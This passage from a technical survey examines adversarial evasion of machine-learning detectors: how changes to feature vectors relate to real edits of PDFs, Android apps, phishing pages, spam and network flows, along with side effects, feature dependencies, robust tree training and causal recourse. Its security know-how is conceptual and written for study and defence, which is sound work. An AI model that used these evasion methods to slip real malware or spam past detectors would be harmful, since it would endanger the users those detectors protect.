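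A feature extractor is *injective* if different objects always get different vectors. Yuan and colleagues' extractor records an address shorter than 53 characters as −1 and a longer one as +1, so addresses of 20 and 50 characters both get −1. This can help an attacker who needs −1, since any short address will do. But an object can have the right vector and still not be what the attacker needs. In the toy detector, a harmless PDF with one script, one opening action and one font has the same vector as the malicious file.

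φ is *surjective* if every vector in the feature space belongs to at least one object. It is not surjective if the space includes vectors for an address of length 0 or a PDF with 1.5 fonts, since no such objects exist. An attacker could easily arrive at 1.5 fonts by following a gradient in small steps. If x + δ* has no matching object, she has to settle for a different vector.

*Differentiability* affects how an attacker searches for a suitable object, not whether one exists. In Yuan and colleagues' extractor, shortening an address from 60 characters to 55 leaves the feature at +1, but shortening it to 50 changes the feature to −1. The slope is zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at the jump, so the gradient gives no indication that shortening the address would change the feature. If φ is differentiable, the attacker can follow the gradient through φ to the object itself, without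 needing an inverse.

If the feature mapping is not surjective, a particular vector may be impossible to realise, and if the mapping is not differentiable, a realisable vector is harder to find. In practice, the attacker usually has to accept an object whose vector is only close to x + δ*.

The difficulty also depends on the direction of the change, as it does with PDFs. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this for Android detectors, whose features mostly record whether something is present (1) or absent (0) in an app. An attacker can change a 0 to a 1 by adding the corresponding code or permission, but changing a 1 to a 0 may require removing something the malware needs.

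### Side-effect features

An attacker who can add exactly the feature she wants will often change others as well. For example, a call to an operating system function needs valid parameters, and may need supporting code that the detector also counts. Transplanted code brought such side-effect features with it in the Android attack. Pierazzi and colleagues write the changes to them as a vector, η, so the model receives

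φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η.

Suppose the attacker in the toy detector example wants to add three fonts, so δ* = (0, 0, 3), which alone would give a score of −0.5. The only pages she can copy into her file come with an action that runs on opening, so η = (0, 1, 0). The actual vector is then (1, 2, 4), the score is 0.5, and the detector flags the file.

For a linear model with weights w, the effect is easy to calculate:

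f(x + δ* + η) = f(x + δ*) + w·η,

where w·η is the sum of the side effects, each multiplied by its weight. The attack survives if w·η is smaller than the margin by which x + δ* evaded the detector. Here, w·η is 1.0 and the margin was only 0.5. With five fonts and the same single action, the margin would have been 1.5, and the file would have passed with a score of −0.5. This is a good reason to aim for a safety margin κ when planning an attack in the feature space.

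Side effects can also help the attacker, because they aren't tied to the gradient and may raise or lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that side effects can't lower the score further if δ* already gives the lowest score that Ω allows. This assumes that δ* + η also satisfies Ω. If Ω limits the number of changed features and the side effects push the total past that limit, the real object could have a lower score than δ* gives.

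Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to projection in numerical optimisation, which moves a point that breaks the constraints to a nearby point that satisfies them. Their diagram shows the realisable vectors as two separate regions, with x + δ* outside both and η as the step back into one of them. The comparison is helpful, but an ordinary projection needs a mathematical description of the region, and nobody has one for all working Android apps. The attacker therefore learns the resulting feature vector only by building the app and extracting its features.

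The equation also assumes that the attacker has a target vector. A mutation search such as EvadeML edits files without calculating δ*, so we cannot divide the final change into an intended part and a side effect.

Side effects are hard to predict partly because they depend on the object being changed. Adding the same code to two programs can change different features in each, for instance if one already contains the supporting code. In their Android attack, Pierazzi and colleagues estimated the effects beforehand by inserting each piece of harmless code into an almost empty app and recording which features appeared. They discarded any piece whose combined features looked malicious, and extracted the features again from the finished app.

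McFadden and colleagues build on this idea. Their attacker has a fixed collection of code fragments, each with a recorded effect on the features, and uses reinforcement learning to learn which fragment to add next and when to submit the app to the detector. The attack excludes fragments that would add no new features or conflict with existing ones. The attacker searches over feature vectors, but each step corresponds to a change she believes she can make to the app. Across seven detectors and three sets of features, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, although the attacker saw only the detector's verdicts, not its scores.

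Predicting side effects is less reliable than measuring them. For the preprocessing attacks in the table above, Yuan and colleagues worked out how the extractor should respond to a changed page and wrote those values into the vector, without tampering with the extractor itself. In the attack on both the address and the HTML, they set 20 features to the value for harmless pages and 11 to the value for phishing pages. Some of the 11 were side effects of changing the address. For example, files on the original site would now count as external.

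The random forest on Zenodo detected only 21% of these predicted vectors but 94% of the real pages edited by the attacker who knew the thresholds. Yuan and colleagues attribute such differences to inaccurate predictions. They add that an attacker with access to the preprocessing would want to do more than imitate an edited page, so the two attacks need not match. On δPhish, the same model's rates were much closer, at 86% and 92%. They take close results like these as evidence that changes to a vector can reproduce the effect of changes to a page. They may be right, but similar detection rates don't show that the two attacks produce the same vectors.

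### When one attack implies the other

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two theorems about when an attack on the vector and an attack on the object go together. They are easiest to understand as a comparison of two sets. The reachable set, R, contains every feature vector that the attacker can produce from the starting object z:

R = {φ(T(z)) : T(z) ⊨ Γ}.

The other set, V, contains every vector that the feature constraints allow:

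V = {x + δ : δ ⊨ Ω}.

The first theorem gives a *necessary condition*. An input-level attack can exist only if a feature-level attack exists:

if some T satisfies T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ satisfies δ ⊨ Ω and f(x + δ) < 0.

To see why, take a sequence of transformations that works. Each transformation shifts the vector by some amount, and the shifts add up to δ† = φ(T(z)) − x. Pierazzi and colleagues assume that Ω follows from Γ, so any change that a valid object can produce must satisfy Ω. Then δ† satisfies Ω and x + δ† evades the detector, which makes δ† a successful feature-level attack. (Their own version of the theorem refers to the δ with the lowest score, which may not exist. If the toy attacker could add any number of fonts, the score would fall forever.)

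This suggests a quick preliminary test. If no allowed vector evades the detector, there is no need to search for an object that does. But the proof depends on every reachable vector being allowed (R ⊆ V). Deriving Ω from complete knowledge of what the attacker can do would guarantee this, but in practice researchers write Ω by hand and may rule out vectors that real objects can produce.

This is a realistic danger. Biggio and colleagues' rule that keyword counts can only rise would have excluded most of the variants that EvadeML used to evade PDFrate, because their script keyword counts fell. Norm budgets can also exclude real attacks. If Ω allows only two additions to the toy file, no feature-level attack exists, but a real attacker would add a third font. A budget of 20 features could have excluded most of the Android attacks on Sec-SVM, which needed far more changes on average.

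The second theorem gives a *sufficient condition*. An input-level attack exists if a feature-level attack exists and the attacker can realise every vector that Ω allows:

1. some δ satisfies δ ⊨ Ω and f(x + δ) < 0;
2. for every δ ⊨ Ω, some T satisfies T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

To prove this, we take the successful δ from the first statement. By the second statement, some T produces this δ. In terms of the two sets, the second statement requires V ⊆ R.

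Pierazzi and colleagues prove the theorem differently. They assume that, for each feature, the attacker knows a transformation that changes it by any amount without changing the others. She can then build δ* one feature at a time. This assumption is stronger than the second statement, although they present it as a restatement. For example, suppose two counts in a file format are always equal, and Ω requires them to change by the same amount. The attacker may be able to realise every allowed vector by changing both counts together, even though she can never change just one. In that case the second statement is true even though the proof's assumption is false.

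Pierazzi and colleagues require *every* allowed vector to be realisable, even though one successful vector would be enough for an attack to exist, because they are also interested in what the attacker knows. A suitable object might exist without her having any way to find it. If she can realise every allowed vector, she can solve the optimisation problem using only the vectors and be sure she can build the result.

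Digital images come close to satisfying this condition if Ω allows only valid pixel values, because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Software rarely satisfies it. If adding one feature always adds another, the vector with only the first feature is not in R, and the second statement is false unless Ω excludes that vector.

A set of constraints can violate both conditions by being too strict in one respect and too loose in another. Biggio and colleagues' rules for PDFs probably did, since they prohibited any count from decreasing but let each count increase independently of the others. With such an Ω, a successful vector may not correspond to any real file, and the detector may be unsafe even if the search finds no successful vector.

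A corollary covers the common case where the sufficient condition holds for only some features. The attacker can then search over those features alone and set δ to zero everywhere else. In the toy detector, if she can add fonts without affecting scripts or opening actions, she considers only perturbations of the form (0, 0, k), where k is a whole number. The score is 1.0 − 0.5k, so k = 3 is enough, and she knows she can build the file. Restricting the search avoids side effects, but if fonts had no weight in the model, it would find nothing, even if changing several other features together would have worked.

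## Changing each feature independently of the others

Feature constraints can tie features together, for example by requiring two counts to rise by the same amount. Many studies leave out such rules and simply give each feature a range of its own, which is independent-feature manipulation. Let Sᵢ be the set of values that the attacker may give feature i, starting from the vector x. The vectors she may produce are then

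V = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ.

This is a product set: x′ belongs to V exactly when x′₁ is in S₁, x′₂ is in S₂, and so on.

In the toy PDF detector, suppose the attacker can't change the single script but can have one to three opening actions and one to six fonts. V then contains 1 × 3 × 6 = 18 vectors. A set is a product set if swapping one feature's values between any two of its vectors always gives vectors that are also in the set. For example, V contains (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 6), and swapping their font counts gives (1, 3, 6) and (1, 1, 1), which are also in V. If a swap gives a vector outside the set, the values allowed for one feature depend on the values of the others.

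The ranges are usually intervals, which makes V a box. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), for instance, each feature has one limit on how far it can fall and another on how far it can rise.

### Why the assumption is convenient

Suppose the score is linear, with weights wᵢ, and the attacker can move feature i up or down by at most εᵢ. Her changes alter the score by

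w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Each term contains only one feature's change. She lowers a feature with a positive weight as far as she can and raises a feature with a negative weight as far as she can, and none of these choices limits the others. The lowest score she can reach is therefore

f(x) − (|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … + |wₙ|εₙ).

The toy detector's weights are 1.5 for scripts, 1.0 for opening actions and −0.5 for fonts. Suppose the attacker can change these counts by at most 0, 1 and 3, respectively. She can then lower the score by at most 1.5 × 0 + 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, which takes the malicious file from 1.0 to −1.5 with the vector (1, 0, 4). If she could add opening actions but not remove them, she would leave that count unchanged and could lower the score only to −0.5.

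This saves the attacker computation. With 100 features and ten possible values for each, V contains 10¹⁰⁰ vectors, but the attacker only has to make 100 separate choices among ten values. The defender can also prove that no vector in the box evades the detector, by checking that the sum of the |wᵢ|εᵢ is no larger than f(x). A search that fails to find an evading vector doesn't prove this. The proof also covers real files if the box contains every vector the attacker can reach.

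This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of one feature on the score depends on the values of the others. Independence is still useful, because if a gradient step takes a feature outside its range, the attacker can move it back to the nearest limit without adjusting the other features.

### Budgets that tie features together

An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change each feature by up to ε, so the allowed changes form a product set. This is not true of the other common norms, ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. With two features and a budget of 1, the attacker can make the change (1, 0) or (0, 1) under all four norms, but can make the change (1, 1) only under ℓ∞, since its size is 1.41 under ℓ2 and 2 under ℓ1 and ℓ0.

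The difference affects the worst case. If we ignore that counts are whole numbers, an attacker with a budget of 1 can lower the toy detector's score by up to 3.0 under ℓ∞, because she can change all three features by 1. Under ℓ2 she can lower it by up to about 1.87. Under ℓ1 she can lower it by up to 1.5, by using the whole budget on the script count.

Under these norm budgets, changing one feature leaves less of the budget for the others, but the attacker can still change any feature alone if the change stays within the budget. A semantic dependency, by contrast, may prevent her from changing a feature alone, however small the change, or force her to change another feature with it.

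### Prices for changing words

Independent changes with a shared budget appear in some of the earliest work on evasion. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer can change any feature to any other value in its domain. Each change carries a penalty, and the penalties add up. The filter uses naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email, then adds up the scores. Each change therefore lowers the total by a fixed amount, whatever else the spammer changes.

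Finding the disguise that takes the least effort is then a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses among items with different weights and values. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But because the features contribute separately, Dalvi and colleagues could approximate the solution to any precision by building it up one feature at a time.

They tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Getting a message through was worth 20 units to the spammer, and her changes reduced that value: by one unit per added word, by 0.1 units per added character, or by one unit per word replaced with a synonym. She never made changes totalling more than 20 units. They also built a filter that accounts for these changes by calculating, for each message, how likely it is that the spammer produced it by disguising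 a different spam message. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed at the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate email.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The results in the right-hand column are impressive, but that filter is given the spammer's exact prices and strategy, and the spammer wrongly believes it is an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding game, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. Words that the spammer added stopped looking harmless, so she dropped them, and then they looked harmless again.

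The penalties for changing features also don't account for everything that makes a message readable. A spammer who replaces a word with a synonym incurs a penalty of one unit whether or not the synonym fits the sentence.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, kept the separate prices but dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. She can only submit feature vectors and see whether the filter blocks them. She has an ideal message, xᵃ, and using a different message x costs her

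a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit.

If the classifier is linear and the features are continuous, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest |wᵢ|/aᵢ, which is how much the score falls per unit of cost. Suppose that in the toy detector, each unit of change costs 10 for scripts, 2 for opening actions and 0.5 for fonts. The ratios are then 0.15, 0.5 and 1.0, so adding fonts is the lowest-cost choice. Bringing the score down to 0 costs 1.0 with fonts, 2.0 with opening actions and about 6.7 with scripts. This assumes that the number of fonts has no upper limit. If it had one, the attacker would add fonts up to the limit and then, if the score were still above 0, change opening actions.

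Features that record only whether a word is present or absent are harder to attack, because the attacker can't adjust them by just the right amount. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. But they also found an algorithm that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes when all changes count equally. It starts from a message that passes the filter, then undoes changes or replaces pairs of changes with single ones, as long as the message still passes. Each step requires that the attacker can undo one change without disturbing the others.

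They tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and let the attacker change only words from a fixed list. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack changed 23 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum entropy filter. The attacks took 261,000 and 119,000 queries respectively. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed about a tenth as many queries and changed slightly more words. At least half of the attacks changed no more than 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict.

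Lowd and Meek call the attacker's freedom to submit any vector "an idealization". They note that in many domains she can make educated guesses about the features. In others, she may not be able to work out how objects are converted into vectors, and so can't construct any vector she likes, a problem they set aside.

### Deleting features

An attacker may also be able to remove features but not choose new values for them. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) lets the attacker set any K features of a sample to zero. Each feature either keeps its original value or becomes zero, and deleting one never affects another. The only constraint across features is the limit K on how many the attacker can delete.

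In a linear classifier, feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the score, so the most harmful deletion for a malicious sample removes the K largest contributions. In the toy file the contributions are 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5. With K = 1, the attacker deletes the script keyword, and the score falls to −0.5. A detector trained against this attacker would rely less on that keyword. This precaution can be useful even though the attack needs its script, because the EvadeML experiments showed that a script can sometimes run without the keyword.

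Globerson and Roweis trained a classifier to do as well as possible after the worst deletion from each training example. Because the worst deletion has a simple form, the training problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. They compared their classifier with an ordinary linear SVM on handwritten digits and spam, using small training sets. As they deleted more pixels from the digits, their classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's. On one of the two spam datasets, their classifier did better even with nothing deleted. On the other, its advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both methods were no better than always guessing the more common class.

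These tests are milder than the attack the theory considers, because Globerson and Roweis deleted features at random and chose K using separate data with the same amount of deletion. The results are good evidence that the method can handle broken sensors and missing words, but weaker evidence that it can resist an attacker who picks the most damaging features.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a sample through a series of splits, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. For example, a split might separate files with fewer than three fonts from the rest. Independent changes suit this structure especially well because each split depends on only one feature. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and lets the attacker change each one by up to ε. At a split on feature j, the attacker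 can move a sample to the other side only if its value for j is within ε of the threshold.

Ordinary training chooses the split that best separates the classes. Chen and colleagues instead choose the split that best separates them after the attacker has moved the samples near the threshold. In their ten-point example, a split on one feature classifies 80% of the points correctly, but an attacker can reduce this to 0%, while a split on the other feature still classifies 70% correctly whatever the attacker does. Finding the attacker's best response exactly is too slow for large models, so for these Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no samples cross the threshold, all the nearby samples end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all switch sides.

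They tested large tree ensembles by searching for a small change to each sample that would fool the model. The table shows the average ℓ∞ norm of these changes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Digits 2 and 6 only | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.168 | 0.406 |
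| Web spam | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |

The search doesn't always find the smallest change. For the digits 2 and 6, a slower method that does find it gave averages of 0.064 for the ordinary model and 0.315 for the robustly trained one, so the search had made the ordinary model look more than twice as robust as it was. Robust training still helped, by a larger factor than in the table.

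On cod-rna, the model lost 8.5 percentage points of accuracy for a small gain in robustness. This loss may be worthwhile if an attacker can reach the whole box, but if dependencies between features keep the attacker from reaching much of it, the defender has given up some of that accuracy to resist vectors that will never occur.

Later work on trees made the limits on each feature more realistic. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) criticises norm budgets for treating all features as equally hard to increase or decrease, when a security feature may be easy to decrease and hard to increase. TREANT, a method by Calzavara and colleagues, lets the user write different rules for different features and gives the attacker an overall budget. But according to *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), TREANT has to compute all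 possible attacks in advance, which takes exponential time. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* allows separate limits for each feature, but its experiments use a single ε for all of them.

### What independence does not mean

Two features are statistically independent in a dataset if knowing the value of one doesn't help you predict the other. The model by Dalvi and colleagues contains both kinds of independence. Its naive Bayes filter assumes that words are statistically independent within each class, and its spammer can change each word separately. Either kind can hold without the other. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, but an attacker can still change one and leave the next alone. Conversely, the numbers of fonts and opening actions might be unrelated across a large collection of PDFs, but an attacker who can only copy pages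 that contain both would increase them together.

Biggio and colleagues' remark that correlated features can't be modified independently is too broad. It is true if the correlation comes from something the attacker can't alter, such as a file format. But malicious PDFs tend to have few fonts only because of the habits of malware authors, and EvadeML broke this correlation by inserting pages into malicious PDFs.

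An attacker with a product set may change every feature at once, not just one at a time. Suppose she can remove the opening action and add one font in the toy detector. Removing the action lowers the score to 0, and adding the font lowers it to 0.5, so the detector still flags the file after either change alone. Making both changes lowers the score to −0.5, and the file passes. An analyst who tested each feature separately would miss this. Lowd and Meek's attacker changes a single continuous feature because that minimizes her cost function, though she may change more.

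An attacker who controls only a few features may still be able to change them independently. Suciu and colleagues call the set of features she can modify her leverage. Their FAIL model describes attackers by their knowledge of the features, algorithm and training instances, and by their leverage. A product set can represent leverage by allowing each feature she can't modify only its original value. But knowing which features she can modify isn't enough to tell whether she can change one without changing another. Suciu and colleagues treat this as a separate question, and ask analysts to state the side effects of each modification.

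One experiment measured the effect of leverage using an existing attack on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker could modify only part of each image, and the experiment discarded her changes to the rest. Her attacks succeeded 4% of the time when she controlled 18% of the image, 34% when she controlled 41%, and 80% when she controlled 62%, the same rate as with the whole image. She could always change the pixels independently, so the lower success rates came entirely from controlling fewer of them.

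The low figures probably understate what such an attacker could do. In the attacker's own tests, 80% of the attacks succeeded at every level of leverage, which suggests that she planned them as if she could change the whole image. An attacker who knew which pixels she could not change could have concentrated on the others.

### Where the assumption fits and where it fails

The assumption that each feature can change independently is nearly true of pixels in a digital image. It also describes broken sensors fairly well, since one pixel in a camera can die without its neighbours failing. A spammer can usually add one word to an email without adding any other, so the assumption works for a filter that records only which words are present. It works less well if the filter also uses the message's length, which rises with every added word. The assumption holds fully for an intruder who can overwrite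 the model's input after all validity checks.

The assumption is false if the feature extractor calculates one feature from others, or if changing one feature changes another. Consider a detector that describes a network connection by its number of packets, its total number of bytes and its average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500 bytes per packet. Suppose an analyst lets the number of packets range from 5 to 20, the total bytes from 2,000 to 10,000, and the average from 200 to 1,000. An attacker who could change each feature independently could choose 20 packets, 2,000 bytes and an average of 1,000. Each value is within its range, but 20 packets with that average would contain 20,000 bytes. The number of packets and the total bytes determine the average, so a real attacker has only two free choices, but the formula for the linear worst case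 would still include three separate reductions in the score.

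## How features depend on one another and what each dependency forbids

An invented score for the detector of packets, bytes and average packet size shows how much difference the dependency between them makes. Let n be the number of packets, B the total bytes and m = B/n the mean packet size. The detector flags a connection, or flow, if the score

s = m/100 + n/10 − B/5000

is above 3. The attacker's flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so m = 500 and s = 5 + 1 − 1 = 5.

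Suppose the attacker can add packets and bytes but not remove any, up to totals of 20 packets and 10,000 bytes. The mean can then range from 5,000/20 = 250 to 10,000/10 = 1,000. If each feature may take any value in its own range, the smallest mean, the fewest packets and the most bytes together give the lowest score, 2.5 + 1 − 2 = 1.5, and the detector would let this vector through.

No flow can have this vector, because 10 packets totalling 10,000 bytes have a mean packet size of 1,000 bytes. A real flow with those packet and byte counts would score 10 + 1 − 2 = 9, which is worse for the attacker than the 5 she started with.

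If m must equal B/n, the attacker can choose only n and B. Adding bytes lowers the last term of the score but raises the mean, and with fewer than 50 packets the rise in the mean affects the score more. The attacker therefore adds no bytes, and the score becomes 50/n + n/10 − 1. This falls as n rises from 10 to 20, but it is still 3.5 at n = 20, so the detector still flags the flow.

Even that flow is impossible, because its ten extra packets would contain no bytes. If each added packet carries at least 40 bytes, for example in its headers, a flow with 20 packets has at least 5,400 bytes and a mean of at least 270 bytes per packet. The lowest score is then 2.7 + 2 − 1.08 = 3.62.

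| Rules on the vector | n | B | m | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each feature | 10 | 10,000 | 250 | 1.5 |
| m = B/n | 20 | 5,000 | 250 | 3.5 |
| m = B/n, and at least 40 bytes per added packet | 20 | 5,400 | 270 | 3.62 |

### When the sets are nested

Each rule only removes vectors, so the sets in the table are nested. The box contains all the vectors with a consistent mean, and these include all the vectors that also obey the 40-byte rule. If nothing else limits the attacker, this last set is her reachable set. A subset can't have a lower minimum than the set that contains it, which is why the scores rise down the table.

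A detector that caught every vector in the box would therefore also catch every flow the attacker can build, as in the necessary condition of Pierazzi and colleagues. Here, a vector in the box evades the detector, but the detector still catches every flow the attacker can build.

A range that is too narrow would break the nesting. An analyst who expects packet sizes to change little might let m fall only to 400. The box would then exclude the real flow with a mean of 270, so a proof about the box would not cover that flow.

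The box exaggerates the danger from an attacker who controls only the traffic, but it exactly describes what an intruder can do if she can overwrite the three features just before the model reads them. She can produce the vector that scores 1.5. If the detector first checks that m = B/n, the lowest score she can reach is 3.5. A test on real flows would find a minimum of 3.62, so it would understate the danger from her and, without that check, miss her attack.

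### Dependencies at each level

Most research on feature constraints concerns tabular data, in which each row is an object and each column is a feature. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the constraints into three groups: which features can change, which values each feature can take, and how features relate to one another. The last group includes both logical rules and statistical patterns, which restrict an attacker in very different ways, so the table below divides the constraints more finely.

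| Dependency | Example | Separate ranges | Rules on the whole vector | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | A count is a whole number | Can enforce it | Can enforce it | Always satisfy it |
| Encoding | A flow has one protocol, stored in several columns | Cannot enforce it | Can enforce it | Always satisfy it |
| Immutability | A date of birth is fixed | Can enforce it | Can enforce it | Attacker has no way to change it |
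| One-way change | Age only rises | Can enforce it | Can enforce it | Depends on the available edits |
| Arithmetic relation | m = B/n | Cannot enforce it | Can enforce it | Satisfy it if the extractor does the calculation |
| Format validity | The parts of a PDF must fit together | Cannot enforce it | Can enforce it as far as someone has written the rules down | Must satisfy whatever the victim's program requires |
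| Causal effect | A higher salary increases savings | Cannot represent it | Can represent it with a causal model | Occurs unless someone prevents it |
| Correlation | Malicious PDFs tend to have few fonts | Nothing to enforce | Nothing to enforce | Can break it, but may attract attention |

### Types and encodings

Many type rules apply to one feature at a time. For example, a packet count must be a whole number, and a yes-or-no feature must be 0 or 1. A separate range for each feature can express these rules, because a range can be any set of values, not just an interval. The rules don't restrict an attacker who changes the object itself, because the extractor only produces values of the right type, such as whole-number packet counts.

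Most models need numbers, so a categorical feature such as protocol, which can be TCP, UDP or ICMP, is usually one-hot encoded as three columns, where one column contains a 1 and the other two contain 0. Only three of the eight possible combinations of zeros and ones are valid. Changing a single column always makes a valid row invalid, so switching from TCP to UDP requires changing two columns together.

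*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that attacks tabular models and scores their robustness. It treats a category as invalid unless exactly one of its columns contains a 1 and the rest contain 0. All zeros can be legitimate, because designers sometimes omit one category's column and let zeros in the remaining columns represent it. Silva and colleagues still count all zeros as invalid because attack algorithms can't distinguish legitimate cases from invalid ones.

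This dependency comes entirely from the encoding. If the attacker treats the protocol as one feature with three possible values, she can choose its value independently of the other features, unless some other rule connects them. AURORA repairs the columns after each constrained attack by setting the highest one to 1 and the others to 0, and it rounds numbers that should be whole.

However, all three of AURORA's conditions for an invalid vector concern categories, so they would not exclude the impossible flow with 10 packets, 10,000 bytes and a mean of 250. The scoring is also lenient because, as Silva and colleagues describe it, the penalty for an invalid category applies only if the altered vector is already further from the original than a threshold calculated from the dataset.

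### Fixed features and one-way changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues give blood group and date of birth as examples of immutable features. Researchers usually mask these features, meaning the attack does not change them.

Masking is a mistake for features that the attacker can't set directly but can still affect. In the flow example, she has no direct control over the mean packet size. If an analyst therefore fixed m at 500, B would have to equal 500n, and the score would be

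s = 5 + n/10 − 500n/5000 = 5,

whatever the number of packets. The analyst would conclude that the attacker can't lower the score at all, although real flows can bring it down to 3.62.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish three kinds of feature when discussing recourse, which is what someone can do to reverse an automated decision such as a refused loan. A bank balance is *actionable* because the applicant can change it directly. A credit score is *mutable but non-actionable* because she can't set it, though it may rise if her salary or savings do. Race is *immutable*. They add that if a feature is immutable, everything that would change it must stay fixed too.

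Some features can change in only one direction. Age is the usual example, and its range starts at the current value. Whether other features are one-way depends on the attacker's tools as well as on what the feature means. Biggio and colleagues assumed that keyword counts in a malicious PDF could only rise, but EvadeML found working files in which they fell. Conserved features stay fixed because the attack needs them, even if the attacker could change them.

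### Arithmetic relations and file formats

Suppose a loan application lists a mortgage debt of 100, a credit card debt of 20 and a total debt of 120. The total must equal the sum of the two debts, so changing any one figure alone makes the application inconsistent. The applicant can change two together, for example by moving 10 from the card to the mortgage and leaving the total at 120. Any two of the figures determine the third, so nearly all the vectors in a box around the original are inconsistent too.

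An inequality is usually less restrictive. A bank may require that a loan not exceed a certain share of the applicant's income. This removes part of the box, but the applicant can still change either figure alone if the loan is below the limit. Rules can also be conditional. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, someone on a temporary visa can't apply for credit, so the value of one feature determines whether another can change.

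*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that assess financial risk, treats vectors that break such rules, for example arithmetic relations between loan fields, as unrealistic because they correspond to invalid financial records. Whether such a record can exist depends on where the numbers come from. An applicant can't change the total if the bank's software adds up the debts, but if applicants enter both the debts and the total, a wrong total can get through unless the software checks it.

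File formats impose similar rules on many features at once. For example, each object in a PDF needs markers for its beginning and end, and an index in the file records where the objects are. An analyst can turn some of these rules into equations between counts, but rarely all of them. Programs often open files that don't fully follow the specification, so an attacker who changes the file itself only has to follow the format rules enforced by the victim's program and any software that handles the file first.

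### Causal effects

Other dependencies come from how the world works. Karimi and colleagues describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank grants the loan if

salary + 5 × balance

reaches $225,000, and she has $200,000. If salary and balance could change independently, she would need either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the bank's total, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Her balance would grow by $3,000 as a result.

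*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes the assumption that one feature can be changed without affecting the others as the independently manipulable features (IMF) assumption. The paper says this assumption may be appropriate for analysing how a classifier behaves, but fails to capture the effects of actions in the real world. Independent-feature and input-level manipulation differ in the same way.

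Causal effects can also work against the person who acts. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender who requires income to exceed spending by at least 1, in arbitrary units. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so under IMF she needs 0.5 more income. But if each extra unit of income leads her to spend α more, an increase of δ improves the difference by only (1 − α)δ. She therefore needs

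δ = 0.5 / (1 − α).

With α = 0.5 she needs an increase of 1, and with α = 0.9 she needs 5. If α is 1 or more, no increase is enough.

Karimi and colleagues prove that someone who changes only the recommended features is guaranteed to reach the recommended vector only if none of those features affects any other feature. Otherwise the person will generally end up with a different vector, though the result may still be favourable, as it was for the applicant who got a raise.

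Karimi and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a German credit dataset. For one 32-year-old man, the method that ignored causal effects recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which they calculated would take 42% less effort. Across 50 people whom the model had classified as risky, recommendations that ignored causal effects required on average 39% more effort with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These differences are estimates, because the researchers assumed a causal diagram and fitted its effects to the data, and nobody followed the recommendations to see whether they worked.

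A causal effect rules out fewer changes than an equation does. A flow's mean must equal B/n, but an applicant who gets a raise could spend all of it and keep her balance at $25,000. She can reach that feature vector, though this takes a second action with its own cost. Karimi and colleagues distinguish *hard* interventions, which cut a feature off from its usual causes, from *additive* ones, which leave those causes in place. Using a greenhouse to control the temperature whatever the altitude is a hard intervention. A dose of insulin is additive because the body's own regulation continues.

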